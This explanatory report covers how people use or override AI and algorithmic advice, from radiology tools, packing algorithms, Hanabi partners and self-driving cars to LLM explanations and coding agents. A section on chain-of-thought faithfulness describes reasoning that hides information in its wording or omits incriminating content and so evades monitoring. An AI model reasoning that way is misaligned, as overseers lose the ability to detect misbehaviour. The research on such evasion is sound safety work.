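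The tools also differed in how well they helped with what the doctors found hard. Lung radiologists worried most about overlooking a nodule, and their tool showed them places to look. Breast radiologists had more trouble judging whether an abnormality was malignant than spotting it. Their tool marked places it classified as malignant but didn't help them judge whether it was right. The bone-age doctors were fairly sure of their answers before they saw the tool's, so they had little doubt for it to reduce.

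The lung radiologists also had the best means of checking, because they could examine a CT scan slice by slice, while the bone-age doctors had one flat image.

With only three departments, nobody can tell how much each of these causes contributed. The lung department, for example, had both a useful tool and a good way to check it. To separate the two, researchers might give some breast radiologists ten minutes per case and see whether they began to investigate the marks. Seniority and attitudes to AI are less likely explanations, because senior and junior doctors used the tools in similar ways and attitudes were similar across the departments. Worry about looking replaceable would not explain why one department behaved so differently from the others, though it might lead a doctor to refuse a tool's advice.

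Opacity probably still contributed by making the marks slower to check. If the mammogram tool had shown that it marked an area because of a change since last year, a radiologist who knew the change was a surgical scar could have dismissed the mark in seconds. A long explanation, however, could take up time she doesn't have. Lebovitz and colleagues think explanations would make a tool's results easier for doctors to use, but would not necessarily make doctors willing to try.

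Because the tool was opaque, the radiologists in the bone-age department also could not tell whether its strategy differed from theirs. They gave more weight to the finger bones than to the wrist, which they considered more variable. They did not know which bones influenced the tool, and one radiologist said they might disagree with it if it relied on the wrist. They were also puzzled that it gave ages in months, since their own method worked in whole years.

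Maps showing which parts of the X-ray most influenced the tool's answer were technically possible, but the hospital's version did not include them. A map highlighting the wrist would have answered the doctors' question and might also have given them a firmer reason to reject the tool's answer.

It is unclear whether patients would have done better if the doctors had relied on the tools more. In one case, a breast radiologist asked a patient to return for more images because of an area the tool had not marked. A colleague looked at the new images and judged the area benign. Following the tool would have spared the patient the second visit. But the researchers did not have the long-term results to show whether the colleague was right, or how many cancers doctors would miss if they trusted the tool whenever it marked nothing.

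### Whether clinicians need explanations

More recent writers disagree about what explanations would do in medicine. *Critical Engagement* (2025), a paper on the ethics of healthcare AI, argues that medical practitioners should be able to understand how a model reaches its recommendations. They could then examine the advice critically and decide whether to change their own judgement, and doing this would improve their practice over time.

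The lung radiologists examined advice critically without any explanation because they could check it against the scan. The argument for explanations is stronger for a task like estimating bone age, where doctors learned nothing new from a second look at the image. It is also stronger when the goal is to help doctors learn. A radiologist who discovers that a circled spot is a nodule has corrected one diagnosis, but she might avoid similar mistakes in future if she also knew which features of the image showed it was one.

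The trade publication DHInsights warns of the opposite danger, that people may treat a plausible explanation as proof that the answer is correct. Its main concern is members of the public who ask chatbots for medical advice. They are less able than a radiologist to spot a bad explanation.

The argument in *Critical Engagement* is about how clinicians should work, and the warning in DHInsights is mostly about other people, so neither shows how explanations change what clinicians do. Researchers could settle this by counting how often clinicians override correct and incorrect advice, with and without explanations.

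### Packers who wanted a bigger box

Lebovitz and colleagues limit their conclusions to decisions where mistakes have serious consequences, and say they may not apply to work such as supply-chain logistics. When a warehouse packer ignores a computer's advice, the usual result is some wasted time and cardboard. Companies can also measure that waste, and can test new advice on hundreds of thousands of packages.

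*Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022) studied packers at Cainiao, the logistics division of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. An algorithm told them which box to use for each order and in what sequence to pack the items, with the aim of filling boxes as fully as possible. Packers departed from its instructions on 5.8 per cent of packages, typically by switching to a larger box, which took longer and used more material.

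The researchers distinguished two reasons for these departures:

- **Information.** The packer knows something the algorithm does not, and her solution is better. For example, she may see that a soft item would be crushed in the recommended box.
- **Complexity.** The algorithm's solution would work, but the packer is unable or unwilling to carry it out exactly. Six items might fit only if she turns a kettle on its side and slides a book under the handle.

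A packer who saves a soft item from being crushed has correctly rejected bad advice, while giving up on the kettle is disuse.

Opacity probably mattered little in the kettle example. The packer can see which box the computer recommends and could easily guess that the choice is meant to save space. But she wants to finish the package quickly, without puzzling over how to pack it, and an explanation of the algorithm would not make the kettle easier to fit.

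### Changing the advice

The researchers therefore used machine learning to predict which packages workers would be likely to move to a larger box, and revised the algorithm to adjust its instructions for those packages in advance. According to WashU Olin's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020), the revised algorithm recommended a larger box for orders likely to confuse workers.

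The researchers tested the revised algorithm from 27 August to 9 September 2018, with 757 workers and 782,360 packages. They randomly assigned each order to the original or the revised algorithm. Because they randomised orders instead of workers, the same packer could handle both kinds, and the results did not depend on one group having faster packers. However, packers who received more sensible advice on some orders may have become readier to follow the algorithm on the rest, which would have made the revised algorithm look less effective than it was.

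*Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* reports results for "targeted" packages, those for which the model predicted that packers would switch to a larger box. Packers switched on 29.5 per cent of these packages with the original algorithm and 23.8 per cent with the revised one. Average packing time for targeted packages fell by 4.5 per cent with the revised algorithm.

The 29.5 per cent rate is about five times the overall rate of departures, so the model was good at finding packages where packers were likely to depart from the advice. But the revised advice prevented only about a fifth of the switches, and packers still chose a larger box than the computer recommended for nearly a quarter of the targeted packages.

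The change itself accounts for part of the fall in switching, because a packer who would have taken the larger box anyway is now told to take it and is recorded as complying. The same problem arose with the air traffic controllers who were offered their own solutions.

The fall in packing time is better evidence that the new advice helped. A packer who starts with the larger box doesn't waste time trying to fill the smaller one. If a package normally takes two minutes, a 4.5 per cent saving is about five seconds. The average saving across all packages would have been smaller, because the revised algorithm changed its advice only for the targeted ones.

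The revised algorithm could also waste cardboard. Suppose that, for 100 targeted packages, packers would have switched to a larger box for about 30 and used the smaller box for the other 70. If the algorithm recommends the larger box for all 100, up to 70 orders will ship in bigger boxes than they need. WashU Olin acknowledges that spending on boxes may rise, but reports that the savings from fewer packing delays are greater.

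### Why the best decision may be poor advice

An algorithm that always recommends the best box is giving the best advice only if people will follow it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, point out that designers often concentrate on predicting outcomes and leave out how a recommendation will affect the person's decision. For a recommendation that a person may refuse, the expected cost is:

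expected cost = *a* × cost if followed + (1 − *a*) × cost if refused

Here *a* is the probability that she follows it. Suppose a packer needs 60 seconds to pack an order in the smaller box and 65 in the larger one, with the price of the extra cardboard converted into seconds. If she refuses the advice, she tries something else and starts again, which takes 90 seconds in total. The figures are invented, but the 70 per cent is close to what happened on targeted packages under the original algorithm:

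| Advice | Cost if followed | Chance she follows it | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Smaller box** | 60 seconds | 70% | 0.70 × 60 + 0.30 × 90 = 69 seconds |
| **Larger box** | 65 seconds | 95% | 0.95 × 65 + 0.05 × 90 = 66.25 seconds |

The smaller box would be faster if packers always used it when told to, but because they sometimes refuse, recommending the larger box saves nearly 3 seconds on average. Recommending the smaller box would be better if packers followed the advice more than about 79 per cent of the time. On an easy order, where 95 per cent would follow it, the expected time would be 61.5 seconds. An algorithm that recommended larger boxes for every order would therefore do worse than one that first predicted which orders were likely to cause trouble and recommended larger boxes only for those.

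The example depends on people following one recommendation more often than the other. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) instead analyse a person who makes a series of decisions. At each step she follows the algorithm with probability *θ*, and otherwise does what she would have done without it. The best decisions can then be poor advice even if she is equally likely to follow every recommendation, because a plan that is excellent if completed may be terrible if abandoned halfway.

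Suppose the smaller box requires two unusual steps. The packer must lay a lamp diagonally across the bottom and then fit books around it. If she does both, packing takes 60 seconds. If she lays the lamp diagonally but packs the books her own way, they don't fit, and she has to empty the box and start again, so packing takes 120 seconds in total. The larger box requires only one unusual step. If she ignores the advice from the start, packing takes 90 seconds, as before.

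If she follows each instruction 70 per cent of the time, the expected costs are:

smaller box = 0.7 × (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 120) + 0.3 × 90 = 81.6 seconds

larger box = 0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × 90 = 72.5 seconds

Recommending the larger box is now better by about 9 seconds, although she is just as likely to follow any single instruction for either box.

The result changes if the packer decides once, at the start, whether to follow the whole plan. The smaller box would then cost 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 90 = 69 seconds and the larger box would still cost 72.5, so the best plan would again be the best advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that this holds in general for all-or-nothing choices. If *R* is the result of carrying out a plan, the expected result is:

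*θ* × *R*(algorithm's plan) + (1 − *θ*) × *R*(person's own plan)

The algorithm's advice affects only the first part of this sum. For any *θ* above zero that does not depend on the plan, the designer should recommend the plan with the best result. So a designer needs to know how people depart from advice as well as how often. The best plan is safe to recommend to a person who will either follow it to the end or reject it outright, but a person who improvises partway through may need a plan that still works after she departs from it.

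### What is lost when advice anticipates refusal

An algorithm that adapts to packers' refusals could stop learning from them. If packers never use the recommended box for a certain lamp, the algorithm may start recommending a larger one. But packers may have refused because the database listed the lamp as shorter than it is. The refusals would stop, and nobody would correct the measurement. Packers would also get less practice with difficult boxes, and the company would have little evidence about whether they had become willing to use them.

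The same approach would be much riskier in radiology. A designer could train the mammogram tool to leave out marks that radiologists usually dismiss. The radiologists would save time and disagree with the tool less often. But their past dismissals show only what they believed after a brief look. If some of the dismissed marks were early cancers, the tool would learn to leave out similar ones, and even a radiologist who had time to check would no longer see those marks.

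## Game partners and self-driving cars

Radiologists and packers could set aside a machine's advice and do the job their own way. That is harder when the machine acts alongside a person or on their behalf. A card player has to respond to whatever her partner does, and a passenger in a self-driving car cannot reject a single lane change and keep the rest of the journey.

### One hint, two meanings

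Researchers often use Hanabi, a cooperative card game, to study teamwork between people and machines. The 50 cards come in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the players build one pile per colour in ascending order. Each player sees her partner's cards but not her own. On her turn she can play a card, discard one, or give a hint, which points out every card of one colour or number in her partner's hand. Hints are limited, but discarding a card restores one. The game ends after three wrong plays, and a perfect score is 25.

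Suppose the red pile has reached 1 and a player has just drawn a card. Her partner tells her that this card is red and, by implication, that her others are not. If the only red card she can see is the 1 on the pile, nine are unaccounted for: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a 5. Only a 2 could be played successfully. If she went only by what the hint literally says, playing the card would fail seven times in nine, or 78 per cent.

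An experienced player might well play the card anyway, because her partner can see it and has used a scarce hint on it. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) describes a human convention in which a hint about a newly drawn card means "play this now", even if the hint doesn't fully identify the card.

A program can learn a different convention, and either one works if both partners use it. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), an earlier paper by the same group (Siu, Peña and colleagues), reports that some programs trained by a method called Other-Play used a colour hint to mean "discard your fifth card". If the new card is a red 4, a player who follows the human convention will play it and lose one of the team's three lives.

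Programs develop private conventions because they usually learn by playing with copies of themselves. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), learning programs from separate training runs scored barely above zero when they played together. Other-Play is a training method meant to prevent this. A program trained with it averaged 22.5 points with programs it had not trained with, but 15.8 with people.

### Good scores with an unpopular partner

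In their 2021 experiment, Siu and colleagues compared Other-Play with SmartBot, a hand-written program that uses common human conventions. Twenty-nine adults played three games with each, without knowing which was which. Most were keen players, and 19 rated their prior experience above 5 on a seven-point scale. All the participants rated their partner after every game and compared the two partners at the end.

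| | Result |
|---|---|
| **Score** | No significant difference between partners (p = .71) |
| **Preference, trust, understanding and reliability, compared at the end** | SmartBot significantly ahead on all four |
| **Trust, rated after each game** | No significant difference |
| **Understanding the partner's intentions, rated after each game** | Experts rated Other-Play lower than novices did |
| **Mental workload, compared at the end** | No clear difference |

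Dislike of the learned partner came mainly from experienced players, who had the most habits that an unfamiliar partner could disrupt. Novices gave the two programs similar ratings after each game. MIT's news article about the study, *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, therefore overstates the result when it reports that people consistently hated playing with the learned partner.

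The scores don't prove that the partners were equally good, because 29 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. But the three people who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play all expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot, even though they scored far lower with it. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. They averaged nearly 22 points a game with Other-Play. Pairs of people on a Hanabi website average 17, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021).

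Siu and colleagues chose these three for their high scores, so they are not typical. The players were not necessarily wrong to prefer SmartBot, since people play games partly for the pleasure of being understood. One participant complained of Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Some players found Other-Play undemanding only because they had stopped trying to cooperate with it. Ignoring a partner's useful hints is a form of disuse, and it probably lowered those players' scores, though the study did not measure by how much.

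Siu and colleagues distinguish two qualities that help partners work together. A predictable partner does what its teammate expects, and a legible partner acts in ways that reveal its intentions. A program that always uses a colour hint to mean "discard your fifth card" is consistent, but a newcomer will find it neither predictable nor legible until she learns what the hint means.

The experiment therefore combined an unfamiliar strategy with hidden workings. Human players often agree on conventions before a game and discuss it afterwards, but the participants could not do this with either program. If the researchers had handed out a page explaining Other-Play's conventions, its hints would have been just as unusual but much easier to understand, though nobody knows whether the experts would then have liked the program.

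### Learned partners that people liked

The group's 2025 experiment had 241 players and eight programs, one of which moved at random. Each person played four games with each of two programs, and the researchers discarded the first game with each as practice. This time SmartBot and Other-Play received similar teamwork ratings, possibly because the players were less experienced. Only 93 of them rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more out of 7, and novices had not objected much to Other-Play in 2021 either.

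Some of the highest ratings went to programs trained by Off-Belief Learning. At the method's first level, the program treats its partner's past moves as if they were random, so it learns little from a hint beyond its literal content. At each later level, it assumes that its partner plays like a program from the level below. None of these programs learned from human games, so people can evidently like a partner that wasn't built to imitate them. They may like it because its hints start from a literal meaning that anyone can follow.

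Players' scores with a program were only weakly related to how they rated it. The correlation was 0.35 with the random program included and 0.20 without it, so score accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings among the other seven.

Obvious blunders seem to have mattered too. Players could press a button whenever they found their partner's last move questionable. In 43 per cent of the cases where they pressed it after the program had played a card, the move was a plain mistake, because the program already had enough information to show that the card would not fit. Many of the other complaints may have been about moves that were unfamiliar or that would help later. Siu and colleagues suggest that designers either train programs to avoid good moves that look like blunders, or explain such moves to people beforehand. The first option could lower the team's score.

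### Measuring whether partners understand each other

A player may say she understands her partner when she doesn't. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) looked at what happened to the cards people played. They calculated each card's chance of failing if hints meant only what they literally stated, as in the 78 per cent example, and compared this with how often such plays actually failed.

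They analysed 425 games from a website whose users publish a system of conventions, and about 2,000 games from a 2017 experiment by Eger and colleagues. In that experiment, people played with one of three hand-written programs, chosen at random for each game. Two programs, Intentional and Full, chose hints to prompt particular actions from the person. Full also interpreted the person's hints as prompts for particular actions. The third, Outer, gave informative hints without reasoning about intentions.

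| Person's partner | Failures predicted from literal hints | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|
| **Another person** | 31.4% | 5.3% |
| **Full** | 38.5% | 14.4% |
| **Intentional** | 37.9% | 17.6% |
| **Outer** | 40.6% | 34.4% |

People played cards that looked about equally risky with all three programs, but they failed about twice as often with Outer. The difference also appeared within individuals. All 22 people who had played at least three games with both Full and Outer beat the literal prediction by more with Full.

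This is good evidence that a partner's choice of hints matters, but weaker evidence that people and programs shared conventions. Of the cards Full pointed out, 57 per cent were playable, compared with 59 per cent for Intentional and 44 per cent for Outer. Someone who played whatever her partner pointed to would therefore have done better with Full or Intentional, even without thinking about intentions. Fukushima and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish this behaviour from shared conventions. The measure also does not cover trust or enjoyment.

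People sometimes played cards that no hint had pointed to, and the results suggest that human habits can also do harm. With human partners, these plays failed 22 per cent of the time, far below the predicted 69 per cent. With the programs, they failed 84 per cent of the time, above the literal prediction of 72 per cent. Players may have seen messages in the programs' moves where there were none. Such plays were rare, at about 5 per cent of the total in each case.

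Other researchers have tried to give programs human habits from the start. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) includes programs that stand in for human players. It also gives language models a written set of conventions from the Hanabi community, which specify the card each hint refers to. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), a study with 94 players, used a learning program that had practised with a rule-based program derived from human play.

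Siu and colleagues point out that records of human games probably don't show how a person changes her play once she loses trust in a machine. A program trained on these records could cooperate well until its first serious mistake, then face a player who behaves unlike any in its training.

### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

A passenger needs to coordinate much less with a car than a Hanabi player does with her partner. The journey will succeed even if the passenger cannot tell why the car left a large gap. She may still want it to drive in a familiar way, and engineers had often assumed that a self-driving car should drive like its owner.

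*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. The students first drove a 9.6-mile route. At a later session they rode as passengers while the simulated car changed lanes and made turns in four styles: aggressive, defensive, their own, and another student's. As in the replay experiment with air traffic controllers, nobody knew that some of the driving was their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings because people in a pilot study had recognised their own jerky braking.

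After each set of rides, the students rated how much they would like each style for everyday use and how similar it was to their own. The researchers used measurements such as the distance to the car in front, the braking distance and the speed in turns to score how defensive each style was.

On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = .012), but they usually believed that they were choosing their own. On each task, between 80 and 93 per cent gave their top rating to the style they thought was most like theirs, and the defensiveness of the style they preferred was strongly correlated with that of the style they thought was theirs (0.86). But between 46 and 67 per cent failed to identify their own driving. One student said of a recording of her own driving that the car had left more room than she would have.

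Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive as they think they drive. But the students may have liked a ride first and then decided that it must resemble their own driving. They gave both ratings in the same interview, so the experiment can't show which came first. The students also had some idea of how they really drove. The correlation between the style they believed was theirs and their real style was 0.40, and someone choosing one of the four styles at random would have been wrong 75 per cent of the time.

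The preference for caution was not universal either. Six of the 15 students never preferred another style to their own. The average choice was significantly more cautious than the students' own driving on only two of the four tasks, and on another it was slightly more aggressive. The main test also treated each student's choices on different tasks as if they came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The simulator did not move, so nobody felt the sharp braking or fast turns that might have made an aggressive style unpleasant.

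Passengers might want more caution because a driver who follows closely knows when she is about to brake, while a passenger has to hope that the car will. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when someone else was in control.

### Later evidence on similarity

More recent research mostly agrees that copying the owner's driving style is a poor rule. In the simulator study *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), people again misidentified their own style, and generally rated it significantly lower than a more passive one. Anxious drivers were less relaxed during the rides and trusted the automation less. The car's style affected defensive drivers' ratings more than aggressive drivers' ratings, so an overly aggressive car might put off defensive drivers more than an overly passive car would annoy aggressive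 ones.

But a person's own driving may still be a useful starting point. The same paper cites strong evidence from earlier research that people's preferences are related to how they drive. If an aggressive driver wants a moderate car and a moderate driver wants a gentle one, a single cautious style would not suit both. *MAVERIC* (2023) presents a system that can adjust a car's style relative to its user's, for example by making the car somewhat less aggressive than the user.

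One study did find a benefit from similarity, though in personality rather than driving. The University of Michigan's *What humans want in an automated vehicle* found that riders felt least safe when they scored highly on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability but the car scored lower. Similarity in extroversion or openness made no difference. The researchers recommended that cars be agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable in general, which suggests these traits may appeal to most riders whether or not they share them.

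Designers also need to find out what each person wants. Recording how people drive won't be enough if they want something different as passengers, much as personalised conflict advice sometimes missed what controllers cared about. Asking people to describe their driving style is unreliable too. Basu and colleagues suggest that cars will need other kinds of guidance, which could include people's reactions to rides in several styles. Even then, a passenger's preferences might change with the situation, as the students' did with the task. She might want longer gaps on a motorway than in town.

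Familiarity matters more if a person has to supervise the car, as with the cruise control that copied skilled drivers. If the car normally brakes much earlier than she would, she may not be able to tell when it is braking too late. She could still learn to predict it, given time, if it always braked at the same distance. A Hanabi player can learn an unusual code in the same way, but the team may lose a life each time she misreads a hint before then.

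## Language-model assistants and coding agents

Unlike a Hanabi program, which cannot explain a strange hint, a language model can produce an explanation for almost anything. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learn from huge amounts of text to write replies in ordinary prose, and they usually give reasons for their answers even when nobody asks. Many also write out their working before they answer, in a passage called a chain of thought or reasoning trace. Readers may feel that this passage reveals the model's hidden workings.

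An expert system could print the rules it had applied, but a language model calculates its answer with billions of numbers in a neural network. The same network also generates the model's explanation of its answer, and that explanation can be clear and persuasive without describing the calculation.

### Reasoning that may not match the computation

Researchers call displayed reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which it can be unfaithful. Suppose a student asks a model to solve a physics problem and mentions that she thinks the answer is 12:

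| What goes wrong | Example | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|---|
| **The reasons come after the answer** | The model adopts 12 because the student suggested it, then writes a calculation that ends in 12. | Add a hint that changes the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions it. |
| **The text helps the model but doesn't describe what it does** | Writing ten lines about pulleys gives the network more steps in which to calculate, but the calculation has little to do with those lines. | Change or delete part of the reasoning, and see whether the answers get worse as expected. |
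| **The wording hides information** | The choice between "so" and "therefore" stores an intermediate result. | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, and see whether the answers get worse. |

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that faithful reasoning can still be wrong. If a model uses the wrong formula and shows it in its reasoning, a student may catch the mistake. If the model instead copies her guess and then writes a plausible calculation, she may think it has confirmed her answer independently.

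AI developers read these traces to look for misbehaviour, and in 2026 several reported that this was becoming harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September, says the model can better control its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it does not show how often Astra's reasoning misleads ordinary users.

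According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind also found the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon model harder to monitor than that of earlier models, though still legible. In its tests, Anthropic consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning, although its more powerful models show less of it. None of the three companies publishes results from a set of tests that covers all three kinds of failure.

Ordinary users may be one step further from the computation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the reasoning rather than the original text.

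Even when people can read a model's original reasoning text, they have trouble telling how the model used it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed one sentence at a time from two models' reasoning about simple maths problems, had the model rewrite a later sentence, and recorded whether its meaning changed. They then showed 80 graduates four earlier sentences and asked which one had influenced the later sentence. Over 50 questions, the graduates chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

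In one problem, a man runs 60-metre sprints. The model's sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" rather than on an earlier sentence that mentioned the distance. The distance was also in the question, so the model could still find it after the researchers removed one mention. Levy and colleagues measured what leads a model to write a particular sentence next, which can differ from what supports its final answer. Their result is good evidence that people cannot reconstruct from the text how the model produced it, but weaker evidence that they cannot judge the argument in it.

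### What explanations and sources do to reliance

Many users take a model's explanation as an account of its workings. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine interpreted its replies as at least somewhat faithful descriptions of how it had reached its answers. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected that idea.

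In the main experiment, 308 adults each answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They saw a prepared answer from an invented assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, and some with both. The last row of the table averages people's accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers:

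| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answers accepted** | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| **Wrong answers accepted** | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| **People's final answers correct** | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Without sources, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

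The best format depends on the assistant's accuracy. If Theta had been right 90 per cent of the time and people had responded in the same way, they would have answered about 74 per cent of the questions correctly with both explanations and sources, and 69 per cent with sources alone. Sources alone would be better only if Theta were right less than about 57 per cent of the time.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had links but didn't click. Those who clicked may also have been more careful in general. Even so, they usually got these questions wrong, although the sources were real and mostly accurate. Links to poorer sources could do harm, since *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they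 give weak support.

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave population figures that put Brazil's share at about half. People still accepted 70 per cent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83 per cent when the explanation was consistent, so some evidently noticed the contradictions.

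### Showing the full reasoning

Palod and colleagues tested whether a model's full reasoning helps people who can't solve a problem themselves. They recruited high-school graduates, 25 for each of five displays, to judge a model's answers to difficult maths, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, half of them right:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
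|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| **Full reasoning** | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| **Summary of the reasoning** | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| **Argument for the answer** | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| **Arguments for and against** | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, acceptance of right answers was 15 points higher when people saw the full reasoning, and acceptance of wrong answers did not rise. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces lead people to accept answers whether they are right or wrong. That conclusion better fits the results for the one-sided argument.

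They recommend giving arguments on both sides, the only display in the table that noticeably lowered acceptance of wrong answers. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so a gap of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance. The 7-point fall in wrong answers accepted is well below that, and the 15-point rise with the full reasoning is barely above it.

The full reasoning may have helped because people could sometimes tell when it was bad. They accepted only 36 per cent of the answers when they found the reasoning unhelpful, and 67 per cent of their judgements were correct. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87 per cent, but only 56 per cent of their judgements were correct.

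People were also poor judges of which text revealed the model's workings. In 83 per cent of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written that argument after the first one had answered. They said the same of the full reasoning in 57 per cent of cases.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in displayed reasoning to see whether people would notice. Each of 800 people saw a picture, a short scenario and a model's judgement of whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated how much they agreed with the judgement and whether they would trust the system to make similar ones:

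| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No planted error** | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| **Missing step** | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| **Contradiction** | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| **Invented detail** | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

A missing step was the hardest error to spot, perhaps because nothing on the screen shows it. Confident wording made people less likely to report an error but did not change how much they trusted the system.

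Trust correlated strongly with agreement with the judgement (0.82), much as people without feedback trusted advisers who agreed with them. Average trust fell by one point when the reasoning contained an invented detail, so Park and colleagues go too far in concluding that users often equate trust with agreement regardless of flaws in the reasoning. People rated the system lower for the kinds of errors they tended to notice. But the researchers had asked them directly about errors, and someone reading a chatbot's reply at home gets no such reminder.

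Prompting people to check has had mixed results. *PaperTrail* (2026) presents an interface that sets an assistant's claims about research papers beside the evidence for them. The interface lowered people's trust in the assistant but did not change how much they relied on it, which the paper attributes partly to the effort of checking.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people used a language model with one of three safeguards: a permanent warning, highlighting of uncertain words, or advice that only implied the answer. All three reduced reliance on wrong answers in at least some settings, but they generally did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the model.

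### Code that works but that nobody wants

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands. It often submits its work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. Pull requests should be a good place to look for strategy mismatch, because code can work and still not be what the maintainers would have written. For example, an agent might fix a bug by adding a large package of outside software when the maintainers would have written ten lines themselves, and both versions could pass every test.

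*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classifies 600 rejected pull requests and finds that most were rejected for reasons other than faulty code or an unwelcome approach. Reviewers had abandoned 38 per cent, and 22 per cent had problems in the code. Only 4 per cent were unwanted features, meaning that maintainers thought the change did not fit the project's goals or did too much. Some of these rejections were disagreements about what to build rather than how to build it.

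*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 353 rejected pull requests. The researchers attributed 35.7 per cent of the rejections to visible failures by the agent and 31.2 per cent to workflow, and found no stated reason for the other 33.1 per cent. Visible failures accounted for 24 per cent of rejections for an agent called Devin and 48 per cent for OpenAI's Codex. These figures don't show that Codex is the worse programmer, because they don't measure how often maintainers accepted each agent's work.

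Other studies come closer to strategy mismatch but still combine it with quality:

- *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) puts 4.4 per cent of 92 rejections down to technical reasons, but counts a poor choice of approach and poor code together.
- *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that another request had superseded 5.9 per cent of 306 rejected fixes. In some cases the replacement offered a better alternative, which could mean a different method or just better code.

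*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) compares coding agents' pull requests with people's. It found that open distrust of AI was rare, with a lack of confidence in AI-written code identified as a reason for rejection in only 0.2 per cent of the agents' cases. Every request rejected for being too large came from an agent. A huge change can be opaque because a reviewer may be able to read every line but have no time to work out what it does.

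None of these studies separates strategy mismatch from quality. They rely mainly on what reviewers wrote, but a maintainer who dislikes an approach may close the request without comment or never return to it. The 4 per cent figure for unwanted features could therefore greatly underestimate mismatch, or overestimate it if many of those features were bad ideas.

A better test would resemble the replay experiment with air traffic controllers. Researchers could ask maintainers to fix several faults, then months later show each maintainer disguised versions of their own and colleagues' fixes, all labelled as an agent's work. If every fix passed the same tests and independent reviewers rated them as equally good, a difference in acceptance between maintainers' own fixes and their colleagues' would be much stronger evidence of mismatch.

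### Plans and permission prompts

Agents also need decisions from their users while they work. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), Anthropic's announcement about its coding agent, reports that users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission to run a command but rejected 39 per cent of its plans.

Users typically see a plan before the agent writes the code, so they are unlikely to reject the plan because of bad code. The 39 per cent is therefore the closest figure here to a measure of strategy mismatch, though a loose one. Anthropic does not say why users rejected the plans. A user may have had another method in mind, or the agent may have misunderstood what she wanted. People who ask for a plan may also have the strongest views on how to do the job. Air traffic controllers refused a quarter of their own solutions when these were disguised, so users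 would probably reject some plans even if the agent planned exactly as they would.

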